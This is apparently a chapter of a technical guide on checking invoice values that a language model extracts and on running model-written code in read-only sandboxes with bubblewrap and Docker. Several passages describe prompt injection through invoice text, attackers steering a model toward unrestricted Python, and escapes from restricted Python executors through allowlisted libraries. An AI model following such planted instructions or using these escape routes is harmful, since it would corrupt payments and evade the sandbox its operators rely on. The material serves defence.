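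| `Hartmann` | `2026-09-14` | `"1200 - 200"` | Reject | Does not fit the pattern for amounts |
| `Hartmann` | `2026-09-14` | `"90.00"`, then `"9000.00"` | Reject | The name `amount` appears twice |
| `Hartmann` | `2026-09-14` | `NaN` | Reject | Not a JSON number, so parsing stops |
| `Hartmann` | `2026-02-31` | `"75.50"` | Reject | Fits the date pattern, but February has no 31st |
| `Hаrtmann` | `2026-09-14` | `"640.00"` | Reject | The second letter is Cyrillic, so the name is not on the list |
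| `Hartmann` | `2026-09-14` | `"4800000.00"` | Reject | Fits the pattern but exceeds 100,000 |
| `Hartmann` | `2026-09-14` | `"12000.00"` | Accept | Passes every check, although the invoice is for 1,200.00 |

Only the check against the supplier list catches the sixth record. Normalising misses it because the Cyrillic and Latin letters look alike but are different characters.

The last record is the most troublesome. The launcher could search the invoice's text for the amount. This would catch some misreadings, but not cases where the model picks the wrong figure from the right page. Comparing the amount with the purchase order, if there is one, is better. Neither check depends on knowing whether an attacker was involved. *SPA* (2026) points out that a system can carry out exactly the steps its user intended and still send money to a bank account that an attacker chose, even without any hidden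 instruction. If the company ever pays invoices automatically, it should take the account number from its own records, not from the invoice.

### Why the amount is text

Computers usually store fractions in binary, where most decimal fractions have no exact form. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives `0.30000000000000004`. Converting to cents afterwards can make the error worse, since `int(19.99 * 100)` gives 1998 instead of 1999. Whole cents avoid the problem because they are integers. According to Bray, parsers agree exactly on integers up to 2⁵³ − 1, positive or negative, which in cents is about 90 trillion dollars. I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON, recommends text for numbers that need more precision (copy at The RFC Archive).

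The launcher should store amounts as whole cents, but the model should return them as decimal text. If the model had to return cents and failed to multiply by 100, it would return 1200 for an invoice of 1,200.00, and the launcher would accept this as 12.00. With decimal text, the model copies the amount printed on the invoice, and the two digits after the point show that it isn't in cents. The launcher then converts the text to cents with Python's `Decimal` type, which calculates in decimal. Currencies without cents, such as the yen, need their own rule.

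### Patterns that stall

A badly written regular expression can hang the launcher. Suppose a developer wants to allow commas in amounts and writes `^([0-9]+,?)+$`. This accepts "1,200", but if the value is thirty digits followed by a letter, Python's engine tries every way of dividing the digits into groups before rejecting it. There are 2²⁹ ways, over 500 million, and each further digit doubles the number. OpenSSF calls the deliberate use of this weakness a *regular expression denial of service*, or ReDoS.

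The fault is a repetition inside another repetition, where both can match the same characters. The pattern `^[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})*$` also allows commas, but it can match any given number in only one way. A length limit also helps, since eleven characters leave at most about a thousand combinations to try. The launcher should check the length before it calls the schema validator, because some validators try the pattern even on a value that is too long.

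### Rejecting a value or repairing it

Strict checks reject some legitimate invoices. If the name O'Brien has a curly apostrophe on an invoice and a straight one on the list, the two don't match, because NFKC leaves the curly apostrophe unchanged. Developers are then tempted to sanitise the value, changing it until it passes.

Removing unwanted characters works for some formats. Okta, a company that sells login software, gives the example of phone numbers, which people write with brackets, dots and hyphens in different places. A program can keep only the digits. But doing the same to an amount turns 12.50 into 1250. Removing forbidden text can also create a new copy of it. If a filter deletes "ab" from the middle of "aabb", the remaining letters form "ab" again. A filter that removes "../" from a path in a single pass can fail in the same way.

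Rejecting a bad value is usually safer than repairing it, because rejection alerts a person that something was wrong, while a bad repair produces a plausible value that nobody has reason to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also recommends rejecting inputs that fail explicit criteria over sanitising them by rules of thumb. The main exception is text whose formatting the application has to keep. If users may submit HTML, the language of web pages, OWASP advises using a library that parses the HTML and removes what is dangerous, because validation and escaping will not help.

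The launcher must run all its checks again after any repair, even a harmless one. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic for JSON that fitted a schema given in the prompt. The most common failure was a reply wrapped in Markdown code fences. Removing the fences leaves the values unchanged, but only 48.0 per cent of the 681 wrapped replies then passed. Most of those that still failed had a field that was too long.

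Validation libraries can also repair input without reporting it. Verma used Pydantic, a popular Python library, with its default settings, which convert some values to the expected type and ignore unknown fields. Developers who want such input rejected have to turn on stricter settings.

Many applications respond to a rejection by sending the error back to the model and asking again. Retrying is reasonable when a bracket is missing but risky when a value is rejected. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to begin with a letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, which a model had returned for a street address. The identifier matched the address, so a retry would lead the model to change a correct value to fit a poor rule. For O'Brien's curly apostrophe, the company should add the second spelling to its supplier list instead of retrying.

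An attacker can exploit rejection to block valid invoices. If the model reads twenty invoices in one request and the launcher rejects the whole reply, one bad invoice blocks nineteen good ones. Sending each invoice in a separate request prevents this. The launcher must also report how many invoices it set aside, since a total that leaves them out may look complete.

### What structured output guarantees

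Many model providers offer *structured output*, a mode meant to make every reply fit a schema. The usual method is *constrained decoding*. A model writes its reply in short pieces called tokens, and at each step the software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid reply. If the schema calls for a digit, the model can't produce a letter there.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small models and fourteen tasks. Between 78.6 and 100 per cent of each model's replies fitted the schema without the constraint, and all of them did with it. In a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, sometimes with a dollar sign, until the constraint forced them to write numbers, which were correct. Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model left out the email with or without the constraint,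 because the schema allowed a list with only one action. A different model included both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models also produce well-formed errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them source texts and schemas. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema in 99.3 per cent of cases, but only 79.8 per cent of its values exactly matched the correct answer. On text taken from scanned documents, the best model's exact-match rate was 67.2 per cent. Exact matching is harsh on names, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American", but it is the right test for an amount of money. Newer models may misread less often, but checking their output against a schema would not show the difference.

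Even the structure of a reply is not always certain. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their providers' structured modes, complied with the schema in 98.8 and 98.3 per cent of calls. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, a widely used constraint engine, accepted JSON that broke the schema. One of these required a value to match exactly one of several types, including both "integer" and "number", so any integer broke the rule by matching both. Large schemas cause more trouble, and no frontier model that *ExtractBench* (2026) tested produced valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields. Three fields are much easier, but the launcher should still validate every reply itself. It has to run some checks in any case, because a schema cannot be used to check a supplier against the company's records.

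Structured output can also force a model to invent a value. If an invoice has no date and the schema requires one, the model must still write eight digits. The schema sent to the model should therefore allow `null` in each field. The launcher's own schema does not allow `null`, so an invoice with a missing value goes to a person.

### What validation cannot decide

Suppose the company adds a fourth field, a description of up to 200 characters, so that the question tool can answer questions about what the company bought. The rounding instruction from the earlier invoice footer would fit in this field and pass every check above, because it consists of ordinary letters and spaces. The model behind the question tool could still follow it.

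*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting values by type. Unlike free text, a number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list has no room for an instruction. In the paper's designs, one model reads the untrusted text and passes only values of these types to a second model, which decides what to do. The designs also keep lists of values short, since an attacker might encode a message in a long series of numbers. By this standard, the supplier's name is safe once the launcher has matched it to the company's list and replaced it with the company's own version.

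The company could also have the first model replace the description with one of twenty categories, such as "office supplies". A supplier might still get an invoice into the wrong category, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such false values from the scope of their defence. If employees need the supplier's actual wording, the field has to remain free text, and a schema can't distinguish a sentence that describes a delivery from one that instructs the next model that reads it.

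## Handing the values over in a read-only file

After the checks, the launcher has a plain record for each invoice, with a supplier number, a date and an amount in cents. It has to pass these records to the totals script so that nothing in the run can change them and an accountant can find out a year later which records produced which total.

The input file sits in a *read-only mount*, a directory that the sandboxed program can read but the operating system will not let it change. The totals script has no line that writes to its input, so the mount mainly guards against mistakes, such as a badly edited output path. The mount matters more for the question tool, because the model might write a program that overwrites the invoice records, either by accident or because an attacker has steered it.

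### The procedure

For each run, the launcher should:

1. create a new directory, in a place where only trusted accounts can write, with one subdirectory for input and another for results;
2. write the checked records as JSON to a new file whose name the launcher chooses, and close the file;
3. record a hash of the input file and a hash of the script;
4. mount the input directory and the script read-only, and the results directory writable;
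5. start the script as an unprivileged user, without network access or inherited environment variables, and with limits on memory, time and output;
6. wait for the sandbox to end, then read the result without following links;
7. log the run, archive the input and delete everything else.

No part of a path should come from the model, because commas can be dangerous as well as dots and slashes. Docker, the most widely used container software, reads a mount's description as a comma-separated list of options. A comma in a path could therefore add an option that nobody intended, which would repeat the interpolation flaw in a command meant to provide protection.

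Closing the file matters for two reasons. Python holds recent output in memory, so the end of an unclosed file may be missing. Linux checks for write access when a process opens a file, not at each write, so if the sandboxed program inherits a file that the launcher still has open for writing, it can write to that file despite the read-only mount. Python does not pass open files to the programs it starts by default, but a shell usually does.

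### The invoice run

The launcher prepares the run in Python:

```
run = tempfile.mkdtemp(dir="/srv/totals/runs")
os.mkdir(run + "/in")
os.mkdir(run + "/out")

data = json.dumps(records).encode("utf-8")
if len(data) > 1_000_000:
    raise ValueError("input too large")
with open(run + "/in/invoices.json", "xb") as f:
    f.write(data)
input_hash = hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()
```

`mkdtemp` creates a directory that has an unpredictable name and that only the launcher's account can enter. The `x` in the file mode makes `open` fail if anything already exists at the file's path, including a link to another file. The launcher hashes the bytes in memory instead of reading the file back from disk, because the file could have changed by then.

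This is the whole of the fixed script, `totals.py`:

```
import json
from collections import defaultdict

with open("/in/invoices.json", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    invoices = json.load(f)

totals = defaultdict(int)
for invoice in invoices:
    totals[invoice["date"][:7]] += invoice["amount"]

with open("/out/totals.json", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    json.dump({"count": len(invoices), "cents": totals}, f)
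```

The launcher starts it with bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that builds a sandbox from command-line options. The tool's command is `bwrap`, and `$run` stands for the directory created above:

```
timeout --signal=KILL 10 bwrap \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
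  --ro-bind "$run/in" /in \
  --ro-bind /srv/totals/totals.py /app/totals.py \
  --bind "$run/out" /out \
  --remount-ro / \
  --chdir /out \
  /usr/bin/prlimit --as=536870912 --cpu=5 --fsize=10000 \
  /usr/bin/python3 -I /app/totals.py
```

The command is written for 64-bit Linux distributions that keep their programs and libraries under `/usr`, as most now do. The launcher should run it from an ordinary account, never as the administrator. Ubuntu and some other distributions restrict a kernel feature that `bwrap` needs, so an administrator may first have to install a security profile for `bwrap`.

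According to *BWRAP(1)*, Arch Linux's copy of the `bwrap` manual, the sandbox starts with an empty file system in memory that is invisible from the host and disappears when the last process exits. The program can therefore access only what the command puts there. `--ro-bind` adds a file or directory from the host read-only, and `--bind` adds one that the program can change. `--remount-ro /` makes the rest of the top level read-only. Because `bwrap` applies these options in order, `--remount-ro /` has to come after the options that create directories there.

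`--unshare-all` isolates several parts of the program's environment from the rest of the system and blocks outside network connections. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which might include a database password. `--new-session` disconnects the program from the terminal so that it can't type commands there. `--die-with-parent` kills any background process still running when `bwrap` ends. In the last line, `-I` makes Python ignore its own environment variables and stops it from looking for modules in the script's directory.

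The limits leave generous room for an honest run:

| Limit | Value | Normal need |
|---|---|---|
| Input file | 1,000,000 bytes | About 200,000 bytes for 2,000 invoices |
| Memory | 512 MiB | A few tens of MiB |
| Processor time | 5 seconds | Well under a second |
| Elapsed time | 10 seconds | About a second |
| Result file | 10,000 bytes | About 500 bytes for 25 months |

A general platform such as Dify has to allow larger values. It accepts text of up to 400,000 characters from each piece of custom code, and whole numbers of up to 19 digits.

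`prlimit` applies the memory limit to each process separately, so a program that starts ten processes can use ten times the limit. It also limits the size of each file but not the number of files. These gaps don't affect the totals script, which starts no other process and writes one file. For generated code, the launcher should limit the run as a whole with a *control group*, a Linux feature that counts the resources used by a group of processes together. The launcher can also create an empty `totals.json` and mount only that file as writable, instead of the directory, so that the program can't create a second file or replace the first with a link.

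With the two invoices that passed all the checks in the earlier table, O'Brien's and Hartmann's, the script writes this result:

`{"count": 2, "cents": {"2026-09": 1320000}}`

That is 13,200.00 instead of 2,400.00, because the mount preserved the model's misreading of Hartmann's invoice along with everything else.

### Two published designs

A 2025 US patent, *Secure code execution for artificial intelligence agents* (Morgan, assigned to the software company Airia), covers a similar sequence. Its first claim describes a "nano sandbox" for running a customer's script as part of an AI agent. The system makes system resources available read-only, adds a temporary directory, defines the network access and sets an input variable. The script runs in the temporary directory and writes to an output file. The system then copies the output elsewhere and destroys the sandbox.

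The claim doesn't specify how the input variable gets its value or require the input to be read-only. A system could fit the claim and still paste the value into the script's source, which would make code injection possible again. A patent claim defines what its owner can stop others from doing, so it is evidence that people build systems this way, but not that the systems are secure.

*sandbubble*, a tool in a single Python file, is closer to the command above. It uses bubblewrap to run Python written by language models, with read-only system directories and a temporary root. Stowers (2026) describes one writable directory from the host "for getting data in and out". This is convenient, but a program can alter its own input there, and afterwards nobody can tell from the directory what the program originally received. A user could put only results in that directory and add a read-only mount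 for the input.

The tool leaves network access on unless the user turns it off, and users have to add their own limits on memory, processor time and output. Stowers recommends it for a company's internal code, not for hostile input from the public. After installation, it runs checks to confirm that the isolation works, a feature worth copying for any sandbox. For the totals script, such a check could run a small program in the same sandbox, have it try to write to `/in`, and report a fault if the write succeeds.

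### What makes the file read-only

Removing write permission from the input file would not be enough to protect it, because a file's owner can restore that permission at any time. In the command above, the host treats the script as a process of the launcher's account, which owns the file. An administrator's process can usually ignore file permissions altogether.

Giving `invoices.json` to another account can stop a program from editing it, but a program that can write to the directory can still delete the file and put a new one in its place. On Linux, deleting or renaming a file requires write permission for its directory, not for the file itself.

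A read-only mount stops both. A *bind mount* makes an existing file or directory visible in a second place, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a read-only setting for each mount. According to the Linux manual page *mount(2)*, a program can write only if neither the mount nor the underlying file system is read-only. The setting applies to everyone who uses that mount, including the file's owner, and blocks deleting, renaming and changing permissions as well as ordinary writes.

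| Attempt | File permissions alone | Read-only mount |
|---|---|---|
| Program writes to a file it owns | Succeeds once the program restores the permission | Fails |
| Program replaces the file | Succeeds if the directory is writable | Fails |
| Program mounts another file over it | Succeeds if the program may mount | Succeeds if the program may mount |
| Process on the host changes the file | Depends on that process's account | Depends on that process's account |

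Developers who create a bind mount by calling the kernel directly can easily leave it writable. The new mount takes its settings from the original, and the kernel ignores a request for read-only access made in the same call, so they have to change the setting with a second call. `bwrap` and Docker do this automatically.

The rest of the file system also needs protection. If a program could write to Python's library, it could change the `json` module. Later runs in the same sandbox would then misread their input, even though the hashes of the input and script still matched. The command above prevents this by mounting `/usr` read-only, remounting the top level and building a new sandbox for every run.

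### The same run in Docker

A company that already uses Docker can start the script like this:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 16 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$run/in",dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/totals/totals.py,dst=/app/totals.py,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$run/out",dst=/out \
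  python:3.14-slim python3 -I /app/totals.py
```

`--read-only` makes the container's own file system read-only, and each `readonly` does the same for one mount. Killing the `docker run` command can leave the container running, so the launcher has to name the container and stop it with `docker kill` when the time limit is reached.

Docker's *Bind mounts* documents several ways to end up with weaker protection than intended:

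- Bind mounts are writable by default, so forgetting one word in the command exposes the input.
- If the source directory does not exist, the older `-v` option creates an empty one, while `--mount` reports an error.
- If another file system is mounted somewhere inside the source directory, that part stays writable on Linux kernels older than 5.12. Adding `bind-recursive=readonly` makes Docker report an error instead.
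- When Docker runs the container as a *service*, its mode for programs that it keeps running across several machines, it ignores the short form `:ro`.

`docker inspect` lists a container's mounts and marks read-only ones with `"RW": false`. Even a correct setting may not cover every route to the directory. *CVE-2026-18171* (August 2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs programs in a virtual machine. The product made the mount read-only inside the machine but shared the directory from the host as writable, so a program could write to it by another path. Restricting access on the host's side fixes this kind of flaw. A trial write to `/in` would not have revealed it, so a reviewer should also look for other paths to the same directory.

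### Why the program must not be able to mount

A program with permission to change mounts could switch the read-only setting off. On Linux, this permission comes from `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, one of the *capabilities* into which Linux divides an administrator's rights. `bwrap` runs the sandboxed program without any capabilities by default, and `--cap-drop ALL` does the same in Docker.

On many systems, however, an ordinary program can create a *user namespace*, a separate set of accounts in which it is the administrator, and then change mounts in its own view of the file system. It still can't make an inherited read-only mount writable, because the kernel locks that setting when the mount passes into a less privileged namespace. The manual page *mount_namespaces(7)* gives an example of such an attempt failing.

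Despite the lock, the program can still mount another file on top of `/in/invoices.json` in a new namespace. The original stays unchanged on the host, but any process in that namespace that opens the path gets the substitute. The command therefore includes `--disable-userns`, which prevents the program from creating further user namespaces. This option requires the sandbox itself to run in a user namespace. `--unshare-all` only tries to create one, so the command also includes `--unshare-user`, which makes `bwrap` stop if the namespace can't be created.

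Some older distributions install `bwrap` as a *setuid* program, which starts with administrator rights no matter who runs it. `--disable-userns` does not work in these installations. *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, April 2026) reported that a local user could take control of a setuid `bwrap` in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 while it was setting up the sandbox. Version 0.11.2 fixed this, and version 0.12.0 no longer supports setuid installation.

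### Changes made from the host

A read-only mount blocks only writes made through that mount. The file still exists on the host, and any process there with the right permissions can change it during the run. Even without an attacker, a second copy of the launcher or a clean-up job can change it by mistake. The directory's unpredictable name and strict permissions prevent most such accidents.

Whether the program in the sandbox sees the change depends on how the file was changed and what the launcher mounted. If someone writes into the existing file, the program sees the new contents at once. If someone replaces the file with a new one of the same name, a mounted directory shows the replacement, but a mount of the single file still shows the original. Careful deployment tools replace files rather than edit them, so a new version of `totals.py` installed this way does not disturb a run in progress.

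The launcher can also give the sandbox its own copy. With `--ro-bind-data`, `bwrap` reads the data from a file that is already open and places a copy inside the sandbox, mounted read-only. Two changes to the command are enough. This line replaces the one that mounts `/in`:

`--ro-bind-data 3 /in/invoices.json`

At the end of the command, after `totals.py`, the launcher adds `3< "$run/in/invoices.json"`, which opens the file as file descriptor 3. Later changes to the file on the host don't affect the program. This is worth doing when other software can access the directory, or when an auditor needs assurance that the program read exactly the bytes that were hashed. A launcher that sends `bwrap` the bytes from memory also avoids the short interval between writing the file and opening it.

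### Links, and changes between check and use

A *symbolic link* is a small file that redirects to another path, and most programs follow it automatically. The sandboxed program could replace `totals.json` with a link to `/srv/payroll/salaries.json`, a path that exists on the host but not inside the sandbox. When the launcher opens the result on the host, it may read the payroll and show it to the employee.

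Checking for a link first and opening the file afterwards is not enough, because a program that is still running can swap the file between the two steps. Security writers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The launcher avoids it by opening the file once, refusing links as it does so, and then examining the file it has opened:

```
flags = os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK
fd = os.open(run + "/out/totals.json", flags)
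with open(fd, "rb") as f:
    if not stat.S_ISREG(os.fstat(fd).st_mode):
        raise ValueError("not an ordinary file")
    result = f.read(10_001)
```

`O_NOFOLLOW` makes the open call fail if the name belongs to a symbolic link. It checks only the last part of the path, which is enough here because the program cannot replace `out` itself. If results could be in subdirectories, the program could replace one of those with a link, and `O_NOFOLLOW` would not catch it. `O_NONBLOCK` keeps the launcher from waiting forever if the name belongs to a named pipe instead of a regular file. The launcher tries to read one byte more than the limit so that it can reject a result that is too long instead of cutting it off.

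Container software has often failed at this point. containerd, which manages containers for Docker and others, restored a log file from a saved container without checking whether it was a link, so someone who displayed the log could see a host file instead. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-53489* lists versions 2.1.9, 2.2.5 and 2.3.2 as repaired. Flatpak, a system for installing sandboxed desktop programs, had a more serious flaw in the directories where applications keep their data. A link there could give an application read and write access to all the host's files. *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026) reports the flaw and its repair.

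The same danger exists before the program starts, when trusted software sets up the mounts. Flatpak let a running application ask to share paths with a new sandbox, and one of those paths could be a link to any file on the host. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-34078*, version 1.16.4 fixed this. In the invoice run, the launcher chooses every source path, so no one else can supply such a link.

The problem in bubblewrap occurred when the tool created a file or directory beneath a mount whose contents an attacker controlled. A link there could redirect the new file to the host. To fix this, `bwrap` now has the kernel resolve the path as if nothing existed outside the sandbox's root directory (McVittie, 2026, *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*). The command for the totals script creates nothing beneath `/out`, which also starts empty. A launcher could have been affected if it reused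 a results directory from an earlier run and mounted something inside it.

runc, the program that Docker normally uses to start containers, had three related flaws in November 2025. In one of them, an attacker replaced a device file with a link while runc was preparing the container, and runc then mounted the link's target as writable. All three flaws could lead to a full escape, but they depended on custom mount settings, which can come with a container image or build file from an untrusted source. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain the repairs, according to Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. Sarai also recommends user namespaces and running as an ordinary user, which would have blocked two of the three.

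### Copying files with `docker cp`

Many developers use `docker cp` to move data into and out of a container. This is the riskiest way to do it while the container is running, because Docker's background service works with administrator rights on paths that the program inside can change. Docker fixed five flaws in this copy function between May and November 2026.

Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41568* describes one of them. Docker worked out where a mount belonged inside the container and then created the file or directory for it. Between these two steps, a program in the container could replace part of the path with a link, causing Docker to create an empty file or directory anywhere on the host. This could stop Docker from restarting or users from logging in. The repair confines the whole operation to the container's root directory, so a late swap can no longer redirect it to the host. Docker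 Scout's *CVE-2026-42306* describes a flaw in which a swap a moment later redirected the mount itself to a path on the host.

Docker Engine 29.5.1 fixed both of these, along with a flaw that made Docker run the container's own decompression program with administrator rights on the host. According to NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*, another flaw let a malicious container create or overwrite files on the host, and Docker fixed it in version 29.7.0. The latest of the five flaws let a process inside a container make a read-only mount writable while `docker cp` was copying files in, and the copied files then changed the directory on the host. Docker's *release notes* (2026) list the fix under version 29.10.1, dated 24 November.

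The procedure above doesn't need `docker cp`. The input is in place before the program starts, and the launcher reads the result from a directory on the host after the program has ended and can no longer swap a path. If a company's existing system depends on the command, it should stop the container before copying.

### Why a no-execute flag does not help much

Linux can also mount a directory with the `noexec` flag, which stops the kernel from directly starting a file in that directory or loading compiled libraries from it. Developers sometimes add the flag to a data directory in the mistaken belief that nothing there can then run as code.

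A Python program is different because the kernel executes the interpreter, `/usr/bin/python3`, which is in another directory. The interpreter then reads the program's file, just as the totals script reads `invoices.json`, and the kernel treats both as ordinary reads. If someone starts Python with the path of a file in `/in`, Python will run that file as a program, even if the directory has the flag. Shells and JavaScript interpreters work the same way.

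Since version 6.14, Linux has let an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow it to execute a given file, but this protects only if the interpreter makes the check. For the totals script, protection comes from the launcher's command, which names the one file Python should run, and from the script, which treats everything in `/in` as data. A reviewer should therefore look for any line that imports a module from a data directory, passes file contents to `exec` or loads a pickle file.

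### Hashes and repeatable runs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the method used above, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Before each run, the launcher should hash the script and start it only if the hash matches that of the version the reviewers approved. Only the account that installs new versions should be able to write to the script's directory. Otherwise someone could replace the script between the comparison and the run.

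For each run, the log should contain the hashes of the input, the script and the result, as well as the time, the Python version and the limits. The launcher must also archive the input, because a hash can verify a file but not restore it. To trace an amount to its source, the accountant also needs the original invoice and the model's reply. In Hartmann's case, the archived input would show that the script received 1,200,000 cents and added it correctly, the model's reply would show 12,000.00, and the invoice would show 1,200.00. The error must therefore have happened when the model read the invoice.

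The accountant can also repeat the run with the archived files. The totals script uses no clock, random numbers or network, so the same input should give the same result, byte for byte. If the hashes of the input and the script match but the new result differs, something else has changed, such as the Python version. A run of generated code can be repeated in the same way, but only if the launcher archives the program, because the model may write a different one if asked again.

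Someone who can change both an archived file and its hash in the log can make the two match. The launcher should therefore send log entries to a system where it can add new ones but not alter old ones.

### What the program can still read

A read-only mount does not keep the data secret. A generated program can copy every invoice in the file into its result, and without the network restriction it could also send them elsewhere. So the launcher should write only the records and fields that the task needs. The totals script, for example, needs dates and amounts but not the supplier number. If the question is about office supplies since March, the launcher can write only those invoices to the file. Mounting all of `/srv` read-only would be easier, but the program could then read the whole payroll, even though it couldn't change it.

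The mount also doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the invoice descriptions. The mount and the hash only ensure that the text stays unchanged, so a model that reads the descriptions may still follow those instructions.

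## Restricting and checking programs that the model writes

In the question tool, the model writes the program itself, so the company has to decide how much the model may write and how the launcher will check it.

### How much the model may write

At one extreme, the model picks from a menu of prepared actions, and at the other it writes any Python program or shell command it likes. In between, it can write queries in a small language or programs in a cut-down version of Python. Four questions about the invoices illustrate the range:

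| What the model writes | A question this can answer | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from prepared actions | "What did we spend in September?" | Anything nobody prepared |
| A query in a small language | "Which suppliers have become more expensive since March?" | Loops, files, the network |
| A program in a subset of Python | "Which suppliers billed the same amount twice within a week?" | Files, the network and most libraries, unless the launcher supplies a function for them |
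| Unrestricted Python or shell | "Fit a trend line to each supplier's prices and draw a chart" | Only what the sandbox blocks |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the menu the *action-selector pattern*. The model acts like a switch statement, which chooses one of several branches in a program. An action can have blanks, such as the month in "total for a month", and the launcher checks their values as it checks invoice fields. The results go to the employee and never back to the model, so a supplier's text can't affect the choice unless an employee pastes it into the question. Even then, the worst outcome is that the model picks the wrong menu item or puts the wrong value in a blank.

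Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judged that this design made an assistant that sorts a user's files immune to instructions hidden in those files, but the assistant lost most of its ability to find files from a vague description. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, similarly advises developers who are tempted to call `exec` on a model's reply to work out what the reply is meant to do and map that to a function on a fixed list.

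A small language lets the model combine operations that the company has prepared. The question about suppliers since March could become this query:

```
{"group_by": "supplier",
 "before":   {"average": "amount", "until": "2026-02-28"},
 "after":    {"average": "amount", "from": "2026-03-01"},
 "keep_if":  ["after", ">", "before"]}
```

The launcher can check the query against a schema, and a short program written by the company computes the answer. The query language cannot name a file or a web address, and it has no loops, so every query finishes. The employee can also read the query easily and see that the tool compared average invoice amounts, which also rise when the company orders more at a time.

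SQL is a ready-made, specialised language, and databases have their own access rights, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it less in need of a sandbox than Python. Whether it needs one less depends on the database, since some let a query read files on the machine.

A search for repeated amounts is easier to write in a subset of Python that has loops and variables. A program with loops may never finish, so the launcher has to limit its time and memory. Unrestricted code can answer every question in the table, but the launcher can no longer determine in advance what a program might do. Permitting only a few shell commands can still leave data exposed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant restricted to `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them, could still put confidential files on a public network drive.

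The launcher, not the model, should set the restriction level. If the model can request full Python whenever the menu of allowed operations seems too small, an attacker who steers the model can make it request full Python.

### From text search to syntax trees

The crudest check searches the program's text for dangerous names such as `eval`. It would reject a harmless program about a supplier called Medieval Crafts, because "Medieval" contains `eval`. It would also miss a program that builds the name from smaller pieces while it runs, since Python can look up a function from its name supplied as text.

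Parsing the program into a syntax tree avoids the false alarm over "Medieval Crafts", which contains the letters "eval" but appears in the tree as a string rather than a function call. A blocklist applied to the tree can then reject calls to `eval` and imports of `os`, the module Python programs use to delete files and start other programs. But the tree contains only the names written in the source, so the blocklist misses a name that the program assembles at run time.

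An allowlist over the tree is much stricter. Suppose the model may write only short arithmetic expressions, such as `sum(amounts) / len(amounts)`. Python parses this one into a division with a function call on each side, and the launcher can check every element:

```
PERMITTED = (ast.Expression, ast.BinOp, ast.Add, ast.Sub,
             ast.Mult, ast.Div, ast.Call, ast.Name,
             ast.Load, ast.Constant)
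NAMES = {"sum", "len", "amounts"}

tree = ast.parse(text, mode="eval")
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if not isinstance(node, PERMITTED):
        raise ValueError("element not permitted")
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id not in NAMES:
        raise ValueError("name not permitted")
```

The launcher rejects dotted attributes, square-bracket indexes and lambdas because they produce tree elements that are not in `PERMITTED`. If an expression passes, the launcher should evaluate the tree it has checked, using its own definitions of the three names, rather than parse the text again.

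This check restricts what an expression can do, but not how much memory or time it uses. An expression that multiplies a one-letter string by a trillion passes the check and then tries to allocate about a terabyte of memory. A deeply nested expression can crash Python during parsing, before the check begins. The launcher therefore needs to limit the expression's length before parsing and its memory use during evaluation.

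### Why lists fail in Python

An analyst would find expressions without dots very limiting. Python programmers usually handle tables with the pandas library, where even grouping invoices requires a dot, as in `invoices.groupby("supplier")`. A checker that permits dots must check what each one gives access to.

A program can get from any Python value to its type, and from there to much of the interpreter. The attack on Semantic Kernel's hotel filter worked this way. Libraries provide another route, because a module that a library imports normally becomes an attribute of that library. If a permitted library has imported `os`, a program can often reach `os` through it without its own import statement. Python marks names as internal only by convention, with a leading underscore, and doesn't block access to them. The developers of pandas and of numpy, a library for numerical work, wrote for people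 who already controlled the machine, so they had no reason to hide their imports.

Several projects have permitted a library without closing this route. Agenta, a platform for developing applications on language models, ran users' code under a package called RestrictedPython but put numpy on the allowlist. This let users with an account escape the restrictions and run any code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026). The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records that in version 1.14.0 of smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, attackers could escape a restricted executor through allowlisted modules and functions. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) describes another escape from the same executor, through the double-underscore attributes that Python uses for its internal links.

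The framework Langroid shows that a sensible list can also fail through ordinary bugs. One of its agents evaluates pandas expressions supplied by a model, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-22276 · Langroid · Langroid* (2025) records a code injection flaw there with a score of 9.8. The developers responded by checking each expression's syntax tree against an allowlist. According to Langroid, the check permits only listed table methods, limits how many can be chained, bounds literal values and allows no variable except the table.

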